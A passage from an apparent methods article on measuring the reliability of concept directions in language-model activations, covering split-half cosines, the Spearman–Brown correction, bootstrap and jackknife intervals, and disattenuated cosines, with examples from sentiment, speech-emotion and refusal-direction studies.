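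Neuroscientists often take the square root of the result. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) list the formula with the square root in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, because they compare noisy recordings with a brain model's prediction, which contains no recording noise. For concept directions, the square root gives the expected cosine between the estimated direction and the true mean difference, which is $\sqrt{0.862} = 0.93$ in the example. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that neuroscientists often confuse $R$ with its square root.

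According to the blog post, the correction also works poorly when split-half values are near zero or negative. A cosine of 0.10 becomes 0.18, but −0.10 becomes −0.22, which can't be a reliability. Averaging the split-half values before correcting them avoids a bias. If two divisions give 0 and 0.4, correcting their average gives 0.33, while averaging the corrected values gives 0.29, because the formula is concave.

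For the difference of means, a researcher can skip the splitting and estimate $V$ from the scatter of the activations, as Varshney did. The results are nearly identical. Splitting is better when examples come in groups, because dividing the data by group also captures errors that examples in a group share.

### Why the correction can fail for probes

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that doubling the sample leaves the target direction unchanged and halves the noise relative to the signal. A fitted probe can violate both assumptions. As noted earlier, halving the data can double the effective penalty and so move the target. The noise in a probe also depends on the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions, and it doesn't simply fall in proportion to one over the sample size.

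The error can be large in unpenalized LDA. Suppose all 4,096 variances are equal and the classes are so far apart that only the estimated covariance adds noise. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the expected cosine between two independent fits is $1-d/N$ when $N$ exceeds $d$. When $N$ is less than $d$, LDA can use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the sample has no variance, and the expected cosine is $(N/d)(1-N/d)$.

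| Examples in the full sample | Split-half cosine | Spearman–Brown prediction | Actual cosine between two full samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

With 10,000 examples, the correction gives about half the true value. With 4,200, its estimate is far too high, because the full sample has barely more examples than dimensions and gives a noisier direction than half the sample would. The formula becomes accurate only when examples greatly outnumber dimensions, and most probing studies have far too few examples for that.

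A ridge penalty makes these extremes smaller, but nobody has shown that the formula holds for penalized logistic probes at the usual sample sizes. It is safer to report a probe's split-half cosine uncorrected, with the number of examples in each half. A researcher who needs the value for the full sample can collect a second sample of the same size.

### Samples that overlap

Some studies compare a direction estimated from a subset of the data with one estimated from all of it. The shared examples introduce the same errors into both directions, which raises their cosine.

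For the difference of means, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $t$ be the ratio of noise to signal for a single example, meaning the expected squared length of its error divided by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. An average of $m$ examples then has a noise-to-signal ratio of $t/m$. Now draw the $m$ examples from a reference set of $N$. Each of them has a weight of $1/m$ in the subset's average and $1/N$ in the reference's, so together the shared examples add $m\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac1N\cdot t = t/N$ to the inner product. The expected cosine is

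$$c \approx \frac{1+t/N}{\sqrt{(1+t/m)(1+t/N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+t/N}{1+t/m}}.$$

Two disjoint sets of $m$ examples would have an expected cosine of $R_m = 1/(1+t/m)$. Eliminating $t$ gives a direct conversion:

$$R_m = \frac{c^2-m/N}{1-m/N}.$$

Braun's convergence curves use this design, with a reference of 500 pairs and 25 subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 for most of the 36 data sets, so Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable direction.

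A cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs converts to 0.86 between disjoint sets of 150, just as 0.9 with 100 pairs converted to only 0.76. Even if there were no true direction, the subset's cosine with the reference would be $\sqrt{m/N}$, which is 0.45 for 100 pairs, 0.55 for 150 and 1 for all 500. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that the direction is converging on anything. The data sets can still be compared with each other, because a higher curve at a given subset size always means less noise. Braun's observation that the directions for easily steered behaviours converge faster doesn't depend on the overlap between subset and reference.

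Refits that each drop a random 20% of the data, like those of Gao and colleagues, share about four fifths of their examples. For the difference of means, their expected cosine is

$$\frac{1+t/N}{1+1.25\,t/N}.$$

This can't fall below 0.8, however noisy the data. A value of 0.99, the median that Gao and colleagues found for the difference of means, corresponds to about 0.96 between independent full samples, and a value of 0.90 to only 0.56. The conversion doesn't apply to their logistic probes. With a preset penalty, one of the 18 settings averaged 0.68, which is below the minimum for a difference of means, so the noise in those probes can't average out as it does in a difference of means.

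In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of agreement for one fitted direction. They used human choices between pairs of chatbot answers to find the direction that best predicts the preferences 941 users share. The activations came from a reward model, a language model trained to score answers.

| What differed between the fits | Cosine | Accuracy on held-out choices |
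|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 0.9999 | 68% |
| Division of the same data into training and test sets | 0.865 | 68% |
| Users, in two halves with nobody in common | 0.372 | 67% |

The first value shows only that the fitting procedure converges. The second comes from training sets that overlap heavily. The loss of overlap only partly explains the fall to 0.372, because each half also contains fewer choices and different people. Even so, a reader who saw only 0.865 would badly overestimate how well a new group of users would reproduce the direction. Accuracy does not reveal this disagreement between the halves, because each half's direction predicts the other half's choices almost as well as the direction fitted to those choices.

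### What to keep together in a split

The two halves can share errors even when they have no examples in common. If four messages with the same mood are also all about parcels, and two fall in each half, the shared topic affects the direction estimated from each half. Splitting by topic, so that all four messages fall in the same half, makes this error independent between the halves. The same applies to messages by one author, recordings of one speaker, or sentences from one template.

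Suppose that a true mean difference has a squared length of 100 and that a researcher records ten speakers. Each speaker's peculiarities add an error with an expected squared length of 200, and each of 80 clips per speaker adds a further error of 2,000. If the researcher splits the clips at random, both halves contain all ten speakers. The average speaker error of $200/10 = 20$ is then common to both halves, and only the clip error of $2000/400 = 5$ is independent:

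$$r = \frac{100+20}{100+20+5} = 0.96.$$

If five speakers go into each half, the speaker error is $200/5 = 40$ and nothing is common to both:

$$r = \frac{100}{100+40+5} = 0.69.$$

Spearman–Brown turns 0.69 into 0.82, which is what ten new speakers would give. The first value describes new clips of the same ten people.

Kuli's speech-emotion study compared directions estimated from disjoint halves of the speakers. The cosine between the two "angry" directions was 0.65, hardly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "sad", the cosine between halves exceeded the cosine with the nearest other emotion by 0.58. The emotions looked more alike when all ten speakers contributed to every direction, and Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to the shared speakers. The neutral recordings may also contribute, because every direction is computed by subtracting the same neutral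 average.

Steering followed the same pattern. Steering towards "sad" worked, while steering towards "angry" or "surprise" produced speech that an emotion classifier scored higher for "happy" than for the intended emotion. At the layer where these cosines were measured, a probe could still tell angry clips from surprised ones with 87.5% accuracy on speakers it had not trained on. Kuli describes only one of the 126 possible divisions of the speakers, so margins as small as 0.05 might not appear in another.

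The right unit to split by depends on the claim. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its data by patient, which suits a claim about new patients. If a researcher only wants to describe a fixed set of topics, differences between those topics aren't noise, and splitting by topic makes the direction look less reliable than it is. Maier and colleagues prove a related result for brain recordings. When the reproducible response differs between repetitions, an estimator that treats all variation between them as noise underestimates the ceiling for those repetitions.

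Splitting the data can't reveal an error that affects all of it. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built directions for eight concepts from 100 pairs of texts and 100 pairs of images, in three models that generate both. The split-half cosine was at least 0.91, except for the emotion and left–right directions from images in two of the models, where it ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. But the text pairs for each concept all use the same template with different subjects, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Both random halves therefore use that template, so high agreement between them doesn't show that another phrasing would give the same direction.

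Eldagla and colleagues tested a shared source of this kind by having two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. The split-half cosine was between 0.85 and 0.99 within each model's texts. The cosine between the two models' directions for the same concept averaged 0.67, and for "repetition" it was −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. More text from either model would have made that model's direction more precise without making the two directions more similar.

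### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said and colleagues focused their study of pleased and annoyed messages on split-half agreement, and their design deals with several of these problems. They ran messages by native writers of each language through three sizes of Gemma 4 and through AfroLlama, and computed the difference of means at every layer, once from the last token and once from the average over tokens.

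They used 10 of the 25 topics to choose a layer and the other 15 to measure agreement there. The highest of several dozen noisy values is usually high partly by luck, and measuring agreement on the topics that selected the layer would include that luck in the result. Each split put seven of the 15 topics in one half and eight in the other, without dividing any topic.

The table shows the split-half cosine for the last token and, after the slash, the accuracy of a logistic probe at the same layer. The probe was trained on messages about the ten selection topics and tested on messages about the other fifteen.

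| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 / 98% | 0.703 / 77% | 0.101 / 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 / 100% | 0.762 / 81% | 0.399 / 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 / 99% | 0.598 / 81% | 0.185 / 63% |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 / 97% | 0.589 / 87% | 0.329 / 74% |

To see how much the result depended on the choice of topics, they repeated the selection and measurement with twenty different splits of the topics between the two roles. English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 cases where every language had a usable layer. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one lucky split, although the 77 cases aren't independent because they reuse the same messages.

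The individual values are much less stable. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 across the twenty allocations. The main allocation happened to favour Hausa, giving the highest agreement of the twenty in three of the four models. Hausa's median agreement over the allocations was between 0.48 and 0.66, depending on the model, compared with 0.589 to 0.762 in the main result.

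The cause of the ranking is unknown. The models' tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces than Hausa words, and Hausa words into more pieces than English words, but the languages also differ in how much text the models were trained on and in who wrote the messages. Each language had three writers who covered separate blocks of topics, so both halves of a split could include the same writer's messages and share that writer's habits. Agreement between the halves would then be higher than it would be with new writers.

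Said and colleagues also compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic probe, using the same layers and the same halves of the evaluation topics. They first converted the weights back to raw activation units to avoid one artificial source of disagreement. The difference of means was more reproducible in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that had a usable layer. Its split-half cosine for English in Gemma 4 E2B, using the last token, was 0.858, compared with 0.516 for the probe. The smallest gap was between 0.460 for the difference of means and 0.371 for the probe. An approximate 95% interval excluded zero for 17 of the 23 gaps.

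The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because they chose the layers based on its agreement and tried only one penalty setting. Still, the theory of fitted probes predicts this result when each half has only about 60 messages and there are far more dimensions than messages. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) found a similar result. It used validation data to choose among twelve candidate directions, including LDA-type and logistic ones with several penalties, and tested how well the chosen direction captured the mean difference in a new group of texts. The plain difference of means did better in 28 conditions and equally well in four, though the test favours it by design because the target is also a mean difference.

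The Yoruba results confirm that a probe can classify messages accurately even when the direction is not reproducible. In Gemma 4 E2B, the probe classified 62.5% of messages correctly, clearly above chance, at a layer where directions from separate topics had a cosine of only 0.101. The probe's own weights were no more reproducible in the matched test, with an agreement of −0.016. As with the eight-story directions, a noisy difference of means still preserves part of the distance between the class averages, which is roughly a third here. Different topics may also contain different clues to the mood, each good enough for some correct guesses.

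A reproducible direction doesn't necessarily represent the intended concept. The Yoruba direction that reproduced message length came from layer 2 of AfroLlama, with an agreement of 0.943 and an overlap with length of 0.997. A rule that picks the layer with the best agreement would have chosen it. Said and colleagues therefore excluded every layer where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer in this case. With a limit of 0.20, the rule selects layer 32, where the agreement is 0.385. Moving the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer was usable, in eight of the 24 combinations. A noisy direction also passes the check more easily, because noise lowers its cosine with any other direction, including length. The check also can't detect a difference that nobody thought to measure, such as the number of negations.

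## Bootstrap and jackknife intervals for a cosine

A measured cosine of 0.86 would change slightly with different example texts, and an interval shows by how much. The bootstrap is the usual general-purpose method, but in thousands of dimensions its standard interval can miss both the true cosine and the measured one. The jackknife, which leaves out one example or group of examples at a time, does better. Its interval is for the cosine expected at the same sample size, which can still be far from the cosine between the true directions.

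### How the bootstrap adds noise

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. For two difference-of-means directions, the steps are:

1. From the $n$ examples in each class, draw $n$ with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate both directions again from the resampled examples.
3. Compute the cosine between them.
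4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap cosines. Sampling and resampling both shift the cosine systematically, and either shift makes the interval inaccurate.

Let $\hat v = \delta + \varepsilon$ be a difference of means from the original sample, with true difference $\delta$ and an error $\varepsilon$ of expected squared length $V$. Resampling adds another error:

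$$\hat v^* = \delta + \varepsilon + \eta.$$

The original error $\varepsilon$ stays in every replicate because all replicates come from the same sample. The new error $\eta$ comes from averaging $n$ draws from examples that scatter about as much as the population does, so its expected squared length is again about $V$. The two errors are perpendicular on average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat v^*\rVert^2 \approx \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2V.$$

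A direction estimated from a bootstrap resample has the same expected squared length as one estimated from half the examples. If the two directions come from independent samples, resampling doesn't change their expected inner product, so the bootstrap cosines centre on the value expected from half the data.

In the earlier example with $\kappa = 12.5$, the true difference has a squared length of 100 and each error adds 16. If two independent samples have identical true directions, the true cosine is 1, the observed cosine is about $100/116 = 0.862$, and the bootstrap cosines centre near $100/132 = 0.758$. If all 4,096 dimensions have equal variance, the bootstrap cosines have a standard deviation of only about 0.005. The percentile interval then runs from about 0.75 to 0.77 and excludes both the true value and the observed one. Drawing more resamples would make the endpoints more precise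 but would not correct this bias.

### When the bootstrap works

The closest published parallel concerns the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Noise inflates this eigenvalue much as it lengthens a mean difference. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, simulated samples of 1,000 examples. With 500 dimensions, normally distributed data and a true eigenvalue of 1, the estimate was too high by 1.88 on average, and the bootstrap overstated its variance by a factor of up to 60. Percentile intervals rarely contained the true value. The bootstrap estimate of bias, which is the average replicate minus the original estimate, was too small in some settings and too large in others.

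The bootstrap became accurate when one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, which makes the problem effectively low-dimensional. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (2021) relates the bootstrap's accuracy to the effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, and puts no limit on the number of dimensions.

The number of effective dimensions also affects whether a percentile interval for a cosine contains the true value. Suppose the true cosine is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 200, so the observed cosine is about 0.495 and the bootstrap cosines centre near 0.490. If the noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the interval is about 0.486 to 0.494 and misses the true value. If the same total noise spreads over only 70 dimensions, including the dimensions that contain the two true differences, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.52.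 This interval contains the true value because the shift, which is the same in both cases, is small compared with the interval's width.

The bootstrap has further problems with fitted probes. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) studies intervals for a single coefficient in linear regression, which is relevant to LDA because two-class LDA weights are proportional to least-squares regression coefficients. With half as many dimensions as examples, resampling whole examples gave intervals 80% wider than necessary for normally distributed data. Another common method, which keeps the inputs fixed and resamples the regression's residuals, gave intervals meant to have 95% coverage that missed the true coefficient about 20% of the time. When the number of dimensions exceeds about 63% of the number of examples, resampling whole examples fails because a resample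 contains only about 63% of the original examples, too few to determine all the coefficients.

Most probing studies have fewer examples than dimensions. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) calculated how resampling behaves in that setting for ridge and logistic regression with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. With a weak penalty, both kinds of bootstrap understated the variance of the ridge weights. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error, but the estimates remained inconsistent. Statisticians are still developing alternatives. *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026) compares several bootstrap variants with the jackknife, again on intervals for a single coefficient, which is simpler than a cosine between two weight vectors.

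### Correcting the interval for bias

A natural repair is to reflect the bootstrap distribution around the observed cosine. If resampling lowers the cosine by 0.104, the original sampling presumably lowered it by a similar amount, so the reflected interval moves up instead of down. Statisticians call this the basic interval. For an observed cosine $c$ and bootstrap percentiles $q_{2.5}$ and $q_{97.5}$, it is

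$$[\,2c - q_{97.5},\ 2c - q_{2.5}\,].$$

In the example with $\kappa = 12.5$, the reflected interval is centred on $2\times0.862 - 0.758 = 0.967$ and runs from about 0.956 to 0.977. It is much closer to the true value of 1 but still excludes it. The original noise lowered the cosine by 0.138, while resampling lowered it by only a further 0.104, because each addition of noise has a smaller effect than the last.

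The standard bias-corrected interval uses the same bootstrap cosines but takes different percentiles of them, depending on how many lie below the observed cosine. Here nearly all of them do, so the method selects the highest bootstrap cosines, around 0.775. No percentile can reach 0.862, let alone 1. El Karoui and Purdom found that bias-corrected intervals performed erratically in their high-dimensional regression simulations.

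### Leaving out one group at a time

The jackknife removes one example or group, recalculates the cosine from the rest, and repeats this for each of the $m$ examples or groups. If $T_{(-j)}$ is the cosine without group $j$ and $\bar T$ is the average of these values, the standard error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(T_{(-j)}-\bar T\right)^2}.$$

The jackknife interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed cosine. Removing one group changes the noise level only slightly, so the interval doesn't shift down to the half-sample value.

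The jackknife interval is usually too wide. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the jackknife variance is on average at least as large as the true variance. For regression coefficients with normally distributed inputs, El Karoui and Purdom proved that it is too large by a factor of $1/(1-d/n)$, which is 2 when there are half as many dimensions as examples. In the cosine example with equal variances, the jackknife gives a standard error of about 0.004, while the cosine varies by about 0.003 between samples. The resulting interval of 0.854 to 0.870 is a little too wide for the expected cosine of 0.862, but it still excludes 1.

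The deletions can also correct the cosine for bias, by extrapolating from how much it falls when one example is missing. The corrected value is $m\,c-(m-1)\bar T$. This table shows where each interval centres when the true cosine is 1:

| Method | κ = 12.5 | κ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.758 | 0.980 |
| Jackknife | 0.862 | 0.990 |
| Reflected bootstrap | 0.967 | 0.9998 |
| Jackknife with bias correction | 0.981 | 0.9999 |

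Both corrections are nearly exact when the directions are reliable, but they fall short when the noise is large and the correction matters most.

### Choosing what to resample

As with splits, the right unit to resample or delete depends on the claim. In the earlier example of ten speakers with 80 clips each, the error had an expected squared length of 22.5, of which 20 came from differences between speakers. Resampling single clips adds an error with an expected squared length of only about 2.7, because every resample contains nearly the same mix of speakers. Resampling whole speakers, each with all their clips, adds about 20. A clip-level interval would therefore be far too narrow for a claim about new speakers. For the same reason, messages on one topic should stay together when resampling or deleting, as should the two messages of a matched pair.

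Sometimes a study includes every condition of interest, so its results don't need to generalize to others. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on comparing patterns of brain activity, give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. Likewise, a researcher interested only in a fixed list of topics can keep those topics and resample only the messages within each one.

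Generalizing in two ways at once needs more care. If every speaker reads every sentence, a researcher might resample speakers and sentences together. Schütt and colleagues show that this counts the measurement noise three times, because resampling speakers alone already includes it, and so does resampling sentences alone. They cancel the surplus by combining three bootstrap variances, here written for speakers and sentences:

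$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{speakers}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sentences}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

A comparison between two layers usually uses the same prompts at both, so the two directions share sampling errors. Varshney measured this effect by comparing the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after 8-bit quantization. The cosine was 0.9999 when both directions came from the same 89 prompts per class. Within either version of the model, directions from disjoint halves of the prompts had a cosine of about 0.98.

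Each resample must therefore contain the same prompts at both layers. If layer 20 copied the activations of layer 10, the cosine would be 1 for every set of prompts, so resampling the same prompts at both layers would always give 1. Resampling each layer separately, at the noise level of the $\kappa = 12.5$ example, would give bootstrap cosines centred near $116/132 = 0.88$ and wrongly suggest that the directions differ.

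Using the same resample at both layers does not remove the bias, because it also doubles the shared error. If the true differences at the two layers were perpendicular but the errors identical, the observed cosine would be about $16/116 = 0.14$ and the bootstrap cosines would centre near $32/132 = 0.24$, further from the true value of 0.

### Duplicates and repeated splits

Putting an interval around a split-half cosine creates another difficulty, because a resample contains duplicates. If a researcher splits the resampled examples at random, copies of one message can land in both halves. Both halves then scatter around the same full-sample estimate and share its error $\varepsilon$, so their expected cosine is

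$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+V}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+3V}.$$

With no true difference, this equals 1/3, whereas it would average 0 if the halves shared no examples. To keep copies of the same example from landing in both halves, the researcher can assign the original examples to halves first and then resample within each half. With grouped data, all copies of a topic or speaker must stay in one half. Schütt and colleagues take a similar precaution when they resample experimental conditions, excluding comparisons of a condition with its own copy.

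The leak also affects the disattenuated cosine, which divides the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the $\kappa = 12.5$ example, a bootstrap cosine of 0.758 should have a reliability of 0.758, which gives a corrected value of 1. This happens if all copies of an example stay in the same half. If copies can land in both halves, the estimated reliability rises to about 0.88 and the corrected cosine falls to 0.86. Estimating the noise from the scatter of the resampled examples fails in the same way, because the scatter reflects only one of the two errors. The cross-split cosine, which multiplies only vectors from disjoint parts of the data, also requires copies to stay within one part.

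Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* tested intervals for a noise-corrected squared correlation on 3,000 simulated neurons, with 40 stimuli and four trials each. The ordinary bootstrap intervals were too low, as one would expect if the correction removed only part of the noise. Two other methods, a bootstrap that simulates new data from a fitted model and an adjusted percentile method, also missed their intended coverage.

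An interval for a disattenuated cosine must also include the uncertainty in the reliabilities. The most widely used method for ordinary correlations leaves this uncertainty out, according to *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation* (Moss, 2022). For example, a measured cosine of 0.40 has a corrected value of 0.80 if both reliabilities are 0.50, but 1.00 if both are 0.40 and 0.67 if both are 0.60. Moss recommends the delta method, which approximates the variance of the corrected value from the joint variation of the correlation and the two reliabilities. A jackknife can estimate the same variance for a cosine by recalculating the cosine and both reliabilities after each deletion.

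The spread of cosines over random splits is not a standard error, because it omits the variation in the full-sample estimate $\hat v$ that new examples would cause. When the halves are equal in size, their two mean differences average to $\hat v$, so one can write them as $\hat v+u$ and $\hat v-u$. Another split changes $u$ but not $\hat v$. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of splits is worse, since the result shrinks towards zero as the number of splits grows, even though the data stay the same.

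The cosines from Varshney's 200 splits within a 4-bit version of the model had a standard deviation of 0.0052. Dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ would give 0.0004 and make trivial differences look significant. Varshney instead uses twice the standard deviation as a margin and describes it as a conservative rule, not a calibrated test.

Random splits inside a bootstrap add variance of their own. Schütt and colleagues had this problem with random cross-validation splits and showed that at least two splits per resample are enough to estimate the extra variance and subtract it.

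### Intervals in the sentiment study

Said and colleagues applied a jackknife to the split-half agreement between directions for pleased and annoyed messages. They removed each of the fifteen evaluation topics in turn, with all four of its pairs, and recalculated the agreement over the same 100 divisions. Because fifteen topics give only a rough estimate of the variance, they multiplied the standard error by 2.14, from Student's $t$ distribution with fourteen degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96.

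They tested the method on simulated data in seven configurations with 16, 64 or 1,536 dimensions, including weak signals, unequal variances, heavy-tailed noise and correlated noise. With 300 data sets per configuration, the intervals contained the correct value in 93.3% to 99.7% of cases. Chance can move a coverage estimate from 300 data sets by a percentage point or two, so 93.3% is compatible with the intended 95%. The highest coverage rates are consistent with the jackknife's tendency to overstate the variance. The correct value in these tests was the average cosine estimate at the same sample size, so good coverage doesn't mean the intervals contain the cosine between the true directions. They did not test coverage for logistic probe weights or for values corrected for noise.

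For probe accuracy, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole topics 1,000 times and kept the fitted probe fixed. This avoids the problem with cosines because accuracy is a simple average of right and wrong answers. But the interval has zero width when the probe makes no errors. For one model, the probe classified every English message correctly, so accuracy was 100% in every resample and the interval ran from 100% to 100%.

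The agreement intervals are computed with the chosen layer fixed. The last column of this table gives the median over the twenty allocations of topics described earlier, with the layer chosen separately for each allocation.

| Model and language | Agreement | 95% interval | Median over allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, English | 0.852 | 0.792 to 0.911 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa | 0.703 | 0.606 to 0.800 | 0.563 |
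| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba | 0.101 | −0.100 to 0.302 | 0.099 |
| AfroLlama, Hausa | 0.589 | 0.551 to 0.627 | 0.484 |

In both Hausa rows, the median lies outside the interval. The procedure selected six different layers for Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B and five in AfroLlama, and the jackknife leaves out this variation. Including it would require repeating the layer selection after every deletion. The evaluation topics also changed, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

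The intervals don't cover new writers either, because deleting one topic leaves the same three writers in the data.

A new style of text can change the target direction itself. In Gemma 4 E4B, the direction from messages written by Hausa speakers had a cosine of 0.576 with the direction from machine translations of English messages on the same topics. Given the reliabilities of the two directions, the expected cosine was 0.819 if only noise separated them. The difference was 0.243, and its jackknife interval, 0.039 to 0.447, excluded zero. With human translations the cosine was lower, at 0.429, but its interval was −0.018 to 0.877, so fifteen topics were too few to tell whether the direction had changed. For some Yoruba comparisons, removing a topic made an estimated reliability negative, so the expected cosine under noise alone had no interval.

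## Correcting a cosine for estimation noise

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to estimate the correlation between two traits from noisy tests of each. He divided the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The same division works for concept directions with independent errors. Sampling noise multiplies their expected cosine by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, so dividing by this factor undoes the attenuation:

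$$\widehat{\cos}_{\mathrm{dis}} = \frac{\cos(\hat v_1,\hat v_2)}{\sqrt{\hat R_1\hat R_2}}.$$

Suppose two difference-of-means directions computed from separate texts have a cosine of 0.60, and their split-half cosines are 0.70 and 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the split-half values into full-sample reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.67. The square root of their product is 0.74, so the corrected, or disattenuated, cosine is $0.60/0.74 = 0.81$. The estimated angle between the true directions is about 36 degrees, compared with 53 degrees between the measured ones.

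The reliabilities must refer to the same amount of data as the cosine. Dividing 0.60 by the uncorrected half-sample values would give 1.01. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) has this mismatch in its correlation between a structural measure of a model's attention heads and each head's measured effect. The correlation uses averages over both halves of the data, but the reliabilities describe single halves, so the paper presents the corrected value as a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

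The correct divisor also depends on how many of the vectors are noisy. If one direction has no sampling error, such as a vector taken from the model's weights, the divisor is $\sqrt R$, where $R$ is the reliability of the other direction. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) describes a similar overcorrection in political science. Researchers estimate traits such as ideology from survey answers, rescale the estimates to unit variance and use them in regressions. After the rescaling, noise multiplies the regression slope by $\sqrt R$, but a common correction (instrumental variables) still divides by $R$. With a reliability of 0.67, this would turn a true slope of 1 into 1.22.

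### Values above 1 and undefined values

A disattenuated cosine can exceed 1 because the measured cosine and the reliabilities all contain errors. When the true cosine is 1, estimates should fall both above and below it. Lowering values above 1 to 1 would make the average too low, so it is better to report them unchanged, with an interval.

When reliability is low, small errors in estimating it can change the corrected cosine greatly. In the Yoruba data of Said and colleagues, directions from native writing and from machine translations had a cosine of 0.296 in Gemma 4 E2B at the last token. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18 and 0.36, so the corrected cosine was 1.15. The 0.18 came from a split-half cosine of 0.101 for native writing, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.302. Replacing 0.101 with 0.302 lowers the corrected cosine to 0.72, and replacing it with 0.02 raises it to 2.5. If the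 split-half cosine is negative, the correction can't be computed because it requires the square root of a negative number.

Software should check each reliability separately. If both are negative, their product is positive, and the formula returns a normal-looking number that means nothing.

Replacing a negative product of estimated reliabilities with a small positive number does not help much. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated a true correlation of 0.4 between two quantities, each measured three times on 50 units with a reliability of 0.2. The product was zero or negative in a sizable share of runs. Smaller replacement values gave larger mean squared errors, because reducing the product from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the multiplier on the measured correlation from 10 to 100.

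When reliability is this low, it is sensible to conclude that the data can't settle the question. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* classifies effects with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and does not take a small correlation with them as evidence of no association. The 0.3 threshold is a convention, but a small cosine between directions estimated this unreliably calls for the same caution.

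### Errors that both directions share

The correction assumes independent errors. If both directions come from the same examples, their errors are usually correlated, and the expected inner product gains a term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_1\cdot\hat v_2] = \delta_1\cdot\delta_2+\operatorname{tr}C_{12}, \qquad C_{12}=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2^\top].$$

$C_{12}$ is the cross-covariance of the errors. Its trace adds up, over all coordinates, the covariance between the first direction's error and the second's.

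In the earlier example with $\kappa = 12.5$, each true difference has a squared length of 100 and each error adds 16. When the two errors were identical, the expected cosine between the estimated directions was 0.14, although the true directions were perpendicular. The standard correction divides this by the reliability of 0.862, which raises it to 0.16 and moves it further from the true value of 0.

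The same happens in general. Dividing by the reliabilities replaces the noisy lengths with the true ones, which leaves

$$\widehat{\cos}_{\mathrm{dis}} \approx \cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)+\frac{\operatorname{tr}C_{12}}{\lVert\delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\delta_2\rVert}.$$

If the true directions in the example were identical, the corrected cosine would be 1.16. Shared errors, as well as chance, can therefore produce a corrected cosine above 1. Varshney's refusal directions before and after 8-bit quantization had a cosine of 0.9999, and directions computed from disjoint halves of the prompts had a cosine of about 0.98. Correcting the first value with the second gives 1.01.

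Shared errors have a limit, because the trace can't exceed $\sqrt{V_1V_2}$ in absolute value. If the reliabilities are accurate, the true cosine lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R_1}{R_1}\cdot\frac{1-R_2}{R_2}}$$

of the disattenuated cosine. This margin is 0.01 when both reliabilities are 0.99 and 1 when both are 0.5. Shared errors are thus almost harmless for very reliable directions and can make the correction useless for poor ones.

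Two directions can also share only some of their examples. Suppose the "happy" and "sad" directions both subtract the same neutral average, which contributes half of the error in each. In the $\kappa = 12.5$ example, the trace is then 8, and if the true directions are perpendicular, their estimates have an expected cosine of 0.07. The bias has the opposite sign if the shared class is the positive pole of one direction and the negative pole of the other.

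### The cross-split cosine

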